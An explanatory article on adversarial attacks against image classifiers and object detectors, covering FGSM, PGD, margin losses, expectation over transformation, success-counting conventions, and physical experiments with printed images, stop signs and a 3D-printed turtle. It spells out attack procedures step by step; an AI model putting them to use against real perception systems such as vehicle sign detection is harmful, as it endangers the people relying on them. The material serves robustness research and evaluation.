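# Non-targeted adversarial attacks on neural networks and their success under sequences of input transformations

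## What a non-targeted attack does and how its success is counted

An adversarial attack on a neural network is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes the network give a wrong answer. Most research on these attacks concerns image classifiers, which give each picture one label from a fixed list. A non-targeted attack succeeds when the classifier returns any label other than the true one, such as "dog" or "teapot" for a picture of a cat. A targeted attack succeeds only when the classifier returns a specific wrong label the attacker chose in advance. Many papers, including *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), call non-targeted attacks "untargeted".

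In early work on these attacks, the attacker fed the altered pixel values directly to the network. In practice, the image usually goes through some other step first, such as printing and photographing, compression, cropping, or random resizing added by a defender. Any of these can erase a small change to the pixels. Whether an attack survives depends a good deal on how the attacker chose the change, and the reported success rate also depends on how the experimenter counted successes.

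### Scores, loss and margin

A classifier takes an input x (for an image, a long list of pixel values, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1) and computes one raw score for each label. Researchers call these scores logits; write zᵢ for the score of label i. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

People read pᵢ as the probability that the network assigns to label i. The classifier predicts the label with the highest score. The true label is y.

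Attackers mostly work with either the cross-entropy loss or the margin. The cross-entropy loss is −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the network gives the true label. It grows as the network becomes less confident in that label, from 0.01 when p_y is 99% to 0.69 at 50% and 4.6 at 1%. The margin is the score of the true label minus the highest score among the other labels, so the network gets the input wrong when the margin is below zero.

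### The attacker's problem

The attacker looks for a perturbation δ, a list of changes to the pixels, that solves

maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i, with x + δ still a valid image.

L is the loss and ε is the perturbation budget. The most common budget in this literature limits the largest change to any single pixel. Others limit the Euclidean length of δ or the number of pixels the attacker may change.

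A non-targeted attack aims to change the model's label, but it follows the loss because the loss changes smoothly, while the label changes in jumps and gives no gradient to follow. The loss is an imperfect substitute. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) tracked the average loss of two attack-resistant models over a 20-step attack, found final values of 0.388 and 0.440, and concluded that average loss does not reliably show which of two models is more robust. Success therefore has to be measured by whether the label changes.

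A targeted attack must make the network output a chosen label t, whereas a non-targeted attack can produce any label but y. Every targeted success is also a non-targeted success, but not the reverse, so a non-targeted attack never needs a larger change and usually needs a much smaller one. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, measured the difference on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with ten labels. They attacked each image toward the wrong labels and recorded the Euclidean length of the smallest change they could find. The length averaged 6.03 for the hardest wrong label, 3.47 for one picked at random, and 1.94 for the easiest, which is in effect the non-targeted case.

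A non-targeted attack may succeed easily but produce an uninteresting error. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) pointed out in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* that on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, such an attack may only make the network mistake one breed of sled dog for another.

The non-targeted goal is easier to reach than a targeted one, but aiming at specific wrong labels can be a better way to reach it. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) describes a "multi-targeted" attack that aims at each wrong label in turn and counts a success if any of the runs works. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) compares the two searches. Runs aimed at the nine highest-scoring wrong labels did better than five restarts of a non-targeted search in 35 of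 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10 (small colour images, ten labels), CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, though on MNIST the non-targeted search mostly did better. On one CIFAR-10 model, 49.4% of images survived the non-targeted search, compared with 37.5% for the targeted runs. A plausible reason is that a non-targeted search moves toward whichever wrong label currently scores highest, and can get stuck there when another label was within reach.

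### One step along the sign of the gradient

The simplest attack comes from pretending that the loss is a straight line near x. Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, the list of slopes that show how fast the loss rises as each pixel rises. Then

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ

Each pixel adds its own term to the sum, so the attacker can deal with each one separately. The best choice within the budget is δᵢ = +ε where the slope is positive and −ε where it is negative, which gives

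x′ = x + ε · sign(g)

and raises the approximate loss by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, named this the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It costs one backward pass through the network.

Suppose a model has two input features and its margin is 4x₁ − x₂. For the input (1, 1), the margin is 3 and the model is right. Raising the loss means lowering the margin, so the attacker decreases the first feature and increases the second. With ε = 0.8, the new input is (0.2, 1.8) and the margin is 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, so the model is now wrong. The margin drops by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, 0.8 × 5 = 4, and any ε above 0.6 would have been enough. Random changes of the same size do much worse because, of the four ways to move both features by 0.8, only this one takes the margin below zero.

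The gap between a chosen change and a random one grows with the number of features. Take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 values, and a linear score whose weights all have size 0.01. Moving every value by 1/255, the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, shifts the score by about 5.9 if every change pushes it in the same direction. With random signs, the typical shift is about 0.015. Goodfellow and colleagues made the general argument that the shift in the score grows in proportion to the number of dimensions while the largest change to any pixel stays the same.

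For a linear model such as logistic regression, FGSM is exact. On a logistic regression that told handwritten 3s from 7s, an attack with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks are vulnerable because they too behave almost linearly. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later found evidence against the strong form of that claim. It traced networks exactly along straight lines and found more bends in the FGSM direction than in random directions, with the original image and its adversarial version in different linear regions. FGSM only needs the signs of the slopes at x to remain a fair guide over a distance of ε, which is possible even if the network is not almost linear.

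### Many small steps

When those signs change along the way, the attack can take shorter steps and recompute the signs after each one. Kurakin and colleagues called their version the basic iterative method. On the usual scale of pixel values from 0 to 255, it works as follows.

1. Start from the original image X.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image and move every pixel value by 1 in the direction of its sign.
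3. Clip each value so that it lies within ε of the original value and between 0 and 255.
4. Repeat from the second step, for min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) rounds in all, which is 20 rounds when ε is 16.

In the two-feature example, steps of 0.2 take the margin from 3 to 2, 1, 0 and −1, and end at the same point as FGSM. Small steps have no advantage on a linear model because its gradient never changes.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a more general form of the same procedure. After each step, the attacker projects the result onto the nearest point within the budget. For a per-pixel budget, this projection is the clipping described above. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) set the standard version, in which the attacker also starts from a random point within the budget and may restart from several, since the slope at the original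 image can be flat or misleading.

Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images. The runs ended at points far apart but with very similar losses, and they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Their most robust CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly. FGSM with a budget of 8 out of 255 reduced its accuracy to 56.1%, while PGD reduced it to 50.0% with seven steps and 45.8% with twenty.

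Later tests supported the conjecture for that team's own networks, but less so for others. In 2020 Croce and Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack and measured 44.0% accuracy on a CIFAR-10 model from the same team, not far below what PGD had found. But across 49 defended models from recent papers, AutoAttack found a lower accuracy than the papers had reported in all but one case, and in 13 of them the difference exceeded ten percentage points. Croce and Hein attributed this to two features of ordinary PGD, its fixed step size and its use of the cross-entropy loss. With a fixed step size, the loss levels off after a few rounds, so running PGD for longer proves little. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with a step of 2ε and halves it when too few recent steps have raised the loss, each time returning to the best point so far.

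### Why a margin loss can guide the search better

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

−(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + Σ pᵢ ∇zᵢ, with the sum over the wrong labels i.

Every term in the gradient contains a factor that approaches zero as the network becomes more confident in the true label. With two labels and a margin of 20, the factor is about e⁻²⁰, or two billionths. FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so a tiny gradient works as well as a large one if the computer can represent it. If the gradient is rounded to exactly zero, its sign is also zero and the attack step leaves the pixel unchanged.

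The attacker can instead maximise the negative of the margin, max zᵢ − z_y, whose gradient has no such factor. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model with a clean accuracy of 81.3% for which the choice of loss mattered a great deal. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy reduced its accuracy only to 79.7%, which suggests near-perfect robustness, but Auto-PGD with a variant of the margin loss reduced it to 44.5%. The variant divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so inflated scores don't protect a network. Dividing this model's scores by a constant, which doesn't change its answers, also made the cross-entropy attack effective. Across all the models in the comparison, average accuracy under the best plain PGD was 54.8% with cross-entropy and 50.4% with the margin.

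Carlini and Wagner had met this problem earlier with an attack that minimises the size of the change plus a constant times an objective. Of the seven objectives they tried, they singled out cross-entropy as the worst. They found that the scores change almost linearly along the line from an image to its adversarial version, so the probabilities follow an S-shaped curve, flat at first and steep later. The average gradient was about 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial one, and no single constant can balance the size of the change against the objective over such a range. *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods* (2020) likewise recommends objectives that act on the raw scores.

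The margin loss is not always the better choice. With only two labels, the gradients of the two losses always point in the same direction, because cross-entropy is then a function of the margin alone. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy was 45.8% after 20 steps with cross-entropy and 46.8% after 30 steps with the margin. An attacker with enough time can run both.

### When something stands between the attacker and the model

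Suppose now that the input passes through several operations before it reaches the classifier. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, write such a transformation sequence as a composition:

t(x) = t_S(… t₂(t₁(x)) …)

In a sequence of transformations t, each operation acts on the result of the one before it, and the relevant loss becomes L(t(x + δ), y). Even the simplest setting includes one transformation, rounding, because stored images hold whole numbers and the attacker's pixel values can be fractional. Carlini and Wagner reported that rounding rarely matters for FGSM at a budget of a tenth of the pixel range, but that it slightly degraded their own attacks, which make much smaller changes.

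The order of the operations matters. The table gives the margin after various operations for the two-feature model, with original input (1, 1) and adversarial input (0.2, 1.8). "Cap" means any value above 1 becomes 1, as in an overexposed photograph.

| Operation before the model | Margin, original input | Margin, adversarial input | Does the attack succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | −1 | Yes |
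| Swap the two features | 3 | 7 | No |
| Double, then cap | 3 | 0.6 | No |
| Cap, then double | 6 | −0.4 | Yes |
| Round to whole numbers | 3 | −2 | Yes |

Doubling and capping undo the attack when applied in one order but not in the other. The swap also undoes it, but only because the attacker did not plan for the swap.

To plan for a sequence, the attacker needs the gradient of the loss through all of it, and the chain rule supplies that. Write J_s for the table of slopes of step s, which records how each output of the step responds to each of its inputs. The gradient at the original input is

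J₁ᵀ J₂ᵀ … J_Sᵀ ∇L

where ∇L is the gradient at the point where the classifier receives its input. The calculation starts at the classifier and passes back through every step. A swap merely exchanges the slopes, and an attacker who includes it moves to (1.8, 0.2), which the swap turns into the (0.2, 1.8) that fools the model. Doubling multiplies the slopes by two.

Other steps, such as capping, destroy the information, because a cap has a slope of zero for any value above it. At (1, 1), doubling gives (2, 2). Both values lie above the cap, so the product of the slopes is zero whatever the other factors are. An attack still exists with a budget of 0.9, because (0.1, 1.9) becomes (0.2, 1) after doubling and capping, and the margin is −0.2. PGD can succeed here with a random start, because the slope in x₁ is nonzero at any point with x₁ below 0.5.

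Rounding is worse because its slope is zero almost everywhere, so no starting point helps. The last row of the table shows that rounding still doesn't protect the network, because a change computed by ignoring the rounding remains after it. Attackers exploit this by using a smooth approximation of such a step to calculate the gradient, while keeping the real step in the forward pass. The approximation has to be reasonably good, and Sitawarin and colleagues warn that one poor approximation in a sequence of transformations could ruin the gradient of the whole sequence.

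### Three ways to count a success

For a fixed model and input pipeline, an adversarial image either succeeds or fails. The usual summary is robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. It is an upper bound on the model's real robustness, since a better attack might fool the model on more inputs.

*On the Security of Randomized Defenses Against Adversarial Samples* (2018) notes that when a classifier includes random steps, the same input may fool it on one draw and not on the next, so it no longer makes sense to speak of a set of adversarial examples. A success rate then means little unless the experimenter says which draws it covers. Three conventions are in use, and the five rows of the table are enough to show how they differ.

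- **On average.** The attack succeeds in three rows of five, or 60%. An attacker scored this way does well to follow the loss averaged over transformations, the idea behind expectation over transformation (EOT).
- **Under every listed transformation.** The attack fails, because two rows defeat it. Here the attacker has to raise the loss wherever it is lowest, the worst-case objective. Sometimes no attack can win: an input with positive features cannot fool this model both with and without the swap.
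- **In at least one of several tries.** The attack succeeds, and a single row would have been enough.

The gap between these conventions grows quickly with the number of draws. If an adversarial image fools a randomised model on 30% of independent draws, then over ten draws it has a 97% chance of fooling the model at least once and about a six in a million chance of fooling it every time. Lengthening the list of transformations can only lower the success rate when the image must fool the model under all of them, and adding tries can only raise it when one success is enough.

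Sitawarin and colleagues usually generated each adversarial image once, classified it ten times with fresh randomness and reported the mean accuracy. They also ran AutoAttack against their randomised model, which had a clean accuracy of 89.0% on a ten-label subset of ImageNet. For the same attack and model, accuracy was 85.5% when averaged this way and 77.3% when a single misclassification at any point during the attack counted as a failure.

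Which count is right depends on what the attacker can do. Someone who controls a fixed model can try many attacks in private and use whichever worked, which is why *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) advises counting an example as broken if any attack breaks it. Against a live randomised system, allowing many tries is a fair model of an attacker who can freely keep submitting inputs, the case described in the title of *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023). It is a poor model of an attacker whose printed sign a car passes only once.

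### Subtracting the errors that were there anyway

Counting an attack as successful if any of many tries produces an error can overstate its success against a randomised model. Such a model sometimes gets clean images wrong too, and the chance of at least one error grows with the number of tries. If it misclassifies a clean image on 5% of draws, that chance is 40% over ten tries and 92% over fifty. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) makes the same point about a classifier that can also refuse to answer, which will probably reject a clean image at least once if the image is submitted often enough.

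Transformations cause the same problem even on a single try, because the classifier may get a blurred or badly lit photograph wrong without any attack. In one set of printed and photographed images, Kurakin and colleagues found that the classifier got 63.6% of the adversarial photographs wrong, but also 20.2% of the photographs of unaltered images. The difference, about 43 percentage points, is an estimate of the attack's effect. Subtracting the rates is a little crude, because the perturbation may happen to correct an image that the camera had spoiled. A cleaner measure counts only images that the model classifies correctly when they are transformed but not attacked. The destruction rate is the share of working adversarial images that a transformation turns back into correctly classified ones. It requires the model to be right about the clean image only before the transformation, not after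 it.

### What the attacker knows

Accuracy under attack also depends on the attacker's access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker has neither, and must either query the model or build the attack on a substitute. An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence it faces, including any transformations and the distribution of their random settings, though not necessarily the values drawn in a given run. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that any convincing test should at least give the attacker the architecture, the training algorithm and the ability to query the model.

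Adversarial training is the standard defence. The developer attacks the model throughout training and teaches it the right labels for the altered inputs. The attack used in training has to be strong. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained against FGSM with a large budget learned to handle FGSM's narrow range of perturbations but had no robustness against PGD.

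## Printed photographs, 2016: attacks that ignore the transformation

In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues tested whether adversarial images still work after being printed and photographed. They computed each perturbation for the digital file, without accounting for the printing, photographing and cropping that followed. They noted that their success rates are therefore a lower bound on what an attacker who planned for those steps could achieve.

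### From file to photograph

The network was Inception v3, an image classifier already trained on ImageNet. The team printed original and adversarial images in pairs on sheets of paper, with a QR code in each corner, and photographed the sheets with a phone. Software located the four codes, straightened the page and cut each picture back to its original size. The team discarded any photograph in which the software missed a code, typically losing 3% to 6% of the images. They deliberately did not control lighting, angle and distance tightly, but they worked in normal indoor light and pointed the camera roughly straight at the page. In their survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) note that the attacks seem to work only within such narrow limits.

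The team tried budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. They used two non-targeted attacks, FGSM (which they call the fast method) and the basic iterative method. They also used a targeted attack, the least-likely-class method, which takes small steps toward the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability for the original picture.

The team ran two experiments for each combination of attack and budget, with 102 images in each experiment. For the average case, they drew images at random. For the prefiltered case, they kept only images that the network classified correctly before the attack and misclassified after it, with a probability of at least 0.8 for its top label and the true label outside its top five. An attacker who has the model can do this filtering before printing, so the team expected it to favour the attack.

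### The destruction rate

Kurakin and colleagues introduced the destruction rate for this experiment. Let C(X, y) be 1 if the network gives image X the label y, and 0 otherwise. Write X for an original image, X′ for its adversarial version, y for the true label and T for the transformation. Then

d = Σ C(X, y) · [1 − C(X′, y)] · C(T(X′), y) / Σ C(X, y) · [1 − C(X′, y)]

with both sums over all the images in the experiment. The denominator counts the attacks that worked on the digital file, and the numerator those that the transformation undid.

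Suppose the network classifies eight of ten original images correctly, and the attack makes it misclassify five of those eight. If the network classifies two of those five adversarial images correctly after they are printed and photographed, the destruction rate is 2/5, or 40%. The calculation excludes the two images the network misclassified originally and the three on which the attack failed.

Under this formula, an attack fails only if the classifier gives the photograph the true label. This is lenient to the least-likely-class method, because an attack that achieved its target label before being photographed still counts as surviving if the photograph gets a different wrong label.

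### The strongest attack on the file was the weakest on paper

The table gives the results at a budget of 16. Its accuracy columns show how often the network's top label was right in the average case.

| Attack | Accuracy, attacked files | Accuracy, photos of attacked images | Accuracy, photos of originals | Destruction rate, average | Destruction rate, prefiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
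| Basic iterative | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Least-likely class (targeted) | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

When the classifier received the image files directly, the least-likely-class method fooled it almost every time, and the fast method was the weakest of the three. Photographing the printed images reversed the order, making the fast method the strongest and the least-likely-class method the weakest. The destruction rate alone could be misleading, since an attack that rarely succeeds on the files has few successes to lose, but the classifier's accuracy on the photographs gives the same ranking.

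The samples are small. About fifty fast attacks worked in the average case, so a destruction rate of 12.5% means roughly six images recovered. The ranking is still convincing because it was the same at all four budgets and in both the average and prefiltered cases. Smaller budgets also made the attacks more fragile. The fast method's average-case destruction rate rose from 12.5% at a budget of 16 to 61.1% at a budget of 2.

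For many of the images that still fooled the network after being printed and photographed, the true label remained among its top five guesses. With the fast method at a budget of 16, the true label was in the top five for 67.7% of the photographs.

### Why a stronger attack can be more fragile

Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative methods rely on subtler perturbations, which printing and photographing are more likely to destroy. Blurring, for example, could do this by averaging neighbouring pixels. It would erase a change that raises one pixel by 8 and lowers its neighbour by 8, but preserve one that raises both by 8. An attack that keeps recomputing its gradient has more opportunity to find changes that blurring would erase, because any change that works on the exact pixels improves its objective.

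Some of FGSM's advantage in the printed photographs may also come simply from making larger changes to the image. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full budget, while the iterative methods do not always use all of it, as the team's example images show. Equal budgets therefore don't guarantee equally large perturbations.

Prefiltering for confident successes lowered the fast method's destruction rate at every budget, as one would expect. To the team's surprise, it raised the rate for both iterative methods at every budget. Their explanation is that an iterative attack often reaches very high confidence through "subtle co-adaptations," in which each pixel's change works only in combination with the exact values of many others. The filter would then select the attacks that depend most on details the camera can't reproduce.

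The filter may also have changed which pictures were in the test. For the basic iterative method, the network classified 72.9% of the photographed originals correctly in the average case and 93.3% in the prefiltered case. For the fast method, the figure rose only from 79.8% to 81.8%. Pictures that the network recognises easily may return to their true label more readily once the camera has weakened the perturbation, which would raise the destruction rate without any co-adaptation. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

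Later researchers described the problem as overfitting. According to *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018), one-step attacks underfit the network because they treat the loss as a straight line, while iterative attacks overfit to its particular weights and so rarely fool other networks. The evidence on that last point is mixed. *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) found that iterative attacks transferred to other ImageNet models better than FGSM in most of the pairs tested, especially between similar networks, so an attack that is fragile to one kind of change can evidently be robust to another.

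### One transformation at a time

Printing and photographing an image changes it in many ways at once. To test some of these changes separately, Kurakin and colleagues artificially applied changes in brightness and contrast, blur, noise and JPEG compression, using 1,000 random ImageNet validation images and again an adversarial perturbation budget of 16.

Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the fast and basic iterative attacks and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid many more, as many as 80% to 90% for the iterative methods, though none of them undid every attack. The fast method was again the most robust.

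*On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports a similar pattern for networks that label every pixel of a scene. All the transformations tested weakened an iterative attack that had not taken them into account, and JPEG compression and blur were among the most effective.

These tests measure each operation alone, and the effect of a sequence isn't simply the sum of the separate results. Suppose an image has a margin of 3 and a perturbation lowers it by 4, to −1. An operation that weakens the perturbation's effect by a fifth leaves the margin at −0.2, so the attack still works. A second operation of the same kind raises the margin to 0.44, and the network classifies the image correctly again. Each operation alone has a destruction rate of zero on this image, but together they undo the attack. Conversely, if two operations each undo the same 80% of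 attacks, applying both may still undo only 80%.

The artificial tests also left out changes of viewpoint. In the photographs, the software used QR codes to correct most of the perspective and scale before the images reached the network, but a camera on a moving car has no such codes.

### Stop signs at two distances

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) took up that case in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. Their main target was YOLO, an object detector, which draws a labelled box around each object it finds in a scene. They photographed stop signs from a car, cropped 100 of them and attacked each with a fast method, an iterative method and L-BFGS, an older method that balances the size of the change against the loss. The budget for the fast attack was 51 out of 255, more than three times the largest that Kurakin and colleagues had used on photographs. They then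 printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, to simulate full-size signs a few metres away.

| Attack on the detector | Signs detected at 0.5 m | Signs detected at 1.5 m | Destruction rate at 0.5 m | Destruction rate at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 28% | – | – |
| Fast | 57% | 29% | 78% | 82% |
| Iterative | 29% | 27% | 32% | 86% |
| L-BFGS | 34% | 33% | 51% | 93% |

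At 1.5 metres, the detector found the attacked signs about as often as the unaltered ones, so the attacks had essentially stopped working. But it also missed 72% of the unaltered signs. The published destruction rates of 86% at 1.5 metres (24 of 28) and 32% at the shorter distance (21 of 65) are consistent with counting only the signs that the detector found in unaltered form at the same distance. This count is fairer than the original formula, but it leaves only 28 signs at 1.5 metres.

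At 0.5 metres, the iterative attack cut detection by more than half. It also survived printing much better than the fast attack, the reverse of what Kurakin and colleagues had found. The larger budget and the different kind of model may explain this, but the result shows that iterative attacks are not always fragile.

Lu and colleagues also printed 30 signs with perturbations built against a traffic-sign classifier. For the fast attack, the destruction rate fell with distance, from 70% at 0.5 metres to 22% (probably two signs out of nine) at 1.5 metres. They attributed this to a coarser pattern that remained visible from further away, and concluded that a perturbation works best at some particular distance, not necessarily the shortest. According to the caption of their results, they ran all these tests on YOLO, so the perturbations were tested on a model they had not been built for.

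For a more realistic test, the team attached printed posters to a real stop sign and drove toward it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely misidentified the altered signs. In one run, it identified a sign as a sports ball in two frames. The team thought this was probably an ordinary detection error.

There is much less evidence on angle. It comes from one poster in the laboratory, which the detector mistook for a toilet from one angle at about 20 centimetres and recognised from every other angle. Lu and colleagues called this a simple experiment and said a comprehensive one was still needed.

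### How far the conclusion followed

From these results, Lu and colleagues argued that a car could ignore the occasional misread frame by taking a majority vote over many frames. This works if an attack succeeds at only a few distances, but not if one perturbation works at most of them. Their experiments provide little evidence about whether such a perturbation exists, because they computed each one from a single view of a sign. They also acknowledged that their attack on the detector was not ideal, because it tried to push all of YOLO's outputs toward zero, including box coordinates that had nothing to do with recognising a stop sign.

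The experiments support only the conclusion that perturbations built for one view often fail at another. The title is much broader, but the text leaves open whether someone could construct examples that work under most viewing conditions.

Other researchers objected quickly. In Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*, Ian Goodfellow said the perturbations "do clearly interfere" with the detector, and the results at 0.5 metres support this. Nicolas Papernot, who had worked with him on earlier attacks, expected a more sophisticated attacker to design a pattern for several angles. David Forsyth, who co-wrote the paper, told Quartz that the correct conclusion was "more research is needed". Within days, *Robust adversarial inputs* (Athalye, 2017) showed that enlarging an ordinary adversarial image by 0.2% could stop it working, but that an image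 built for many scales and rotations remained adversarial under them.

That October, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) made a narrower claim in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. Another team had built stop signs that fooled a classifier from various distances and angles. Lu and colleagues ran two standard detectors on that team's images and videos, and both found the altered signs about as well as real ones. They argued that the other team had cropped each photograph closely around the sign and resized it, which removes most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector has to locate the sign on its own, and its boxes are never quite accurate, so the pattern reaches the final classification step shifted and rescaled. This is a good reason to expect detectors to be harder to fool, but the other team hadn't built its signs to fool a detector,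 so the test had the same limitation as the one in July.

Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), three of the same four researchers, closed much of that gap in December with *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They designed each pattern to work across frames from many videos, and the detector then missed the sign in most new frames as well. The patterns had to be large and obvious, and only the most extreme of the three fooled the detector with any regularity when printed.

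The same experiments give the clearest evidence that small perturbations built for one image are more fragile than multi-view patterns. The detector missed all ten signs with such perturbations, but found all ten after the team halved the image resolution and then restored it. When the team did the same to 110 frames carrying one of the multi-view patterns, detections rose only from 1 to 8. The team hypothesises that a tiny perturbation works by adding up many small numerical effects, which any disturbance can spoil, while a large one works as a pattern that the network recognises.

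Even attacks designed for changing viewpoints could fail at views their designers left out. *ShapeShifter* (2018) describes three printed stop sign designs that fooled a detector from several distances and angles. At five feet and 60 degrees, however, the detector recognised all three as stop signs. The designers attributed this to not having simulated the distortion caused by the viewing angle.

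## The 3D-printed turtle: averaging the loss over transformations

If a perturbation built for one view fails at others, the attacker can build one for many views at once. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, made this a general method called expectation over transformation (EOT). They used it to make a 3D-printed turtle that an ImageNet classifier labelled "rifle" from most angles.

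### How EOT works

The attacker first chooses a distribution T of transformations, such as rotations and changes in brightness, with a range for each. The aim is to find one perturbation that works well on average over random draws from T. For a non-targeted attack, this means

maximise E[L(t(x + δ), y)], with t drawn from T, subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

E stands for the average over the draws. The attacker usually can't compute this average exactly, so the attack estimates it at each step:

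1. Draw several transformations from T.
2. Apply each one to the current image and compute the classifier's loss on each result.
3. Use the chain rule to compute the gradient of each loss with respect to the image before transformation.
4. Average these gradients, move the image a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and return it to the budget.
5. Repeat with new draws.

Because the sampled transformations keep changing, the perturbation can't depend on the details of any one of them. But the average of a few gradients is noisy, which becomes a serious problem against heavily randomised defences.

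Athalye and colleagues wrote the method for targeted attacks. If c is the wrong label the attacker wants and x′ is the altered input, their objective is

maximise E[log P(c | t(x′)) − λ ‖LAB(t(x′)) − LAB(t(x))‖₂].

The first term rewards confidence in the label c, and the second penalises visible change. LAB is a colour space in which distances roughly match the differences people perceive, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The non-targeted form replaces log P(c | t(x′)) with the loss on the true label, and can keep the penalty or use a fixed budget, as above.

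The penalty compares the two images after the transformation because that is what a viewer sees. For a 3D object, x is the texture, a flat colour pattern that a renderer wraps around the shape, and t produces a picture of the textured object in some pose. For a fixed pose and lighting, each pixel of that picture is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so the rendering has the form Mx + b. The gradient with respect to the texture is Mᵀ times the gradient with respect to the picture. M and b change with the pose, and recomputing them takes a lot of computation, so the team averaged over 40 poses at a time and replaced as few as eight of them at each step.

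### Why more transformations need a larger budget

In the earlier two-feature model, the margin is 4x₁ − x₂ and the input is (1, 1). The FGSM perturbation at ε = 0.8 lowers the margin to −1, but raises it to 7 if a transformation swaps the features before they reach the model. If the swap happens half the time, the average margin is 3, the same as before the attack.

EOT averages the slopes of the margin. They are 4 and −1 without the swap, and −1 and 4 with it, so both average 1.5. The attacker should therefore lower both features. Lowering each by ε gives a margin of 3 − 3ε with or without the swap. This margin is negative once ε exceeds 1. At ε = 1.1, the input becomes (−0.1, −0.1) and the margin is −0.3.

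No perturbation with a smaller budget can do this. The two margins add up to 6 + 3(δ₁ + δ₂), so both can be negative only if δ₁ + δ₂ is below −2, which requires ε above 1. Without the swap, any ε above 0.6 was enough.

Athalye and colleagues report the same pattern for images. An image that must survive rotations of up to 30 degrees needs a smaller perturbation than one that must survive rotation, translation and rescaling. Their average perturbation per pixel was about 100 times larger for 3D objects than for flat images, but they set the penalty differently in the two experiments, so the wider range of views may not explain all of the difference.

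When the budget is too small to beat every transformation, the average loss can be a poor guide to the success rate. At ε = 0.8, lowering both features gives (0.2, 0.2) and a margin of 0.6 with or without the swap, so the attack never works. The FGSM perturbation has a much worse average margin, 3, but fools the model half the time. If the model has two labels and the margin is the difference between their scores, average cross-entropy ranks the FGSM perturbation higher, at 0.66 compared with 0.44 for lowering both features. Even so, a gradient search starting from (1, 1) ends at (0.2, 0.2), because the average slopes at the starting point favor lowering both features. A random start can lead the search to the better perturbation.

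### The turtle and the baseball

Athalye and colleagues attacked Inception v3, the type of classifier Kurakin and colleagues had used, and chose the target labels at random. For the flat images, they took 1,000 ImageNet pictures and tested each adversarial version under 1,000 random transformations. These included rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way, rescaling by a factor of 0.9 to 1.4, shifts, noise and small changes in brightness. For the simulated objects, they made 20 textures for each of ten 3D models, one per target label, and tested each of the 200 textures in 100 random poses.

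They then printed a turtle with the target "rifle" and a baseball with the target "espresso", and took 100 photographs of each. For these objects, they widened the range of sampled transformations to include camera noise, lighting from half to double the original brightness, and errors in each colour channel, since the printer's colours varied between prints.

| Test | Target label | Another wrong label | True label | True label, unperturbed version |
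|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images | 96.4% | 2.7% | 0.9% | 70.0% |
| 200 simulated objects | 83.4% | 15.5% | 1.1% | 68.8% |
| Printed turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% | 100% |
| Printed baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% | 100% |

Any wrong label counts as a non-targeted success, so the non-targeted rates are 99.1%, 98.9%, 98% and 90%. They differ most from the targeted rates for the baseball, which the classifier labelled "espresso" in 59 photographs but got wrong in 90. The other wrong labels were often close to the target. After "rifle", the most common labels for the turtle were "revolver" and "holster", so the perturbation still had much of its intended effect when the label was not "rifle". The team counted any of ImageNet's five turtle labels as correct, so none of the turtle's 98 errors was a confusion between turtle species.

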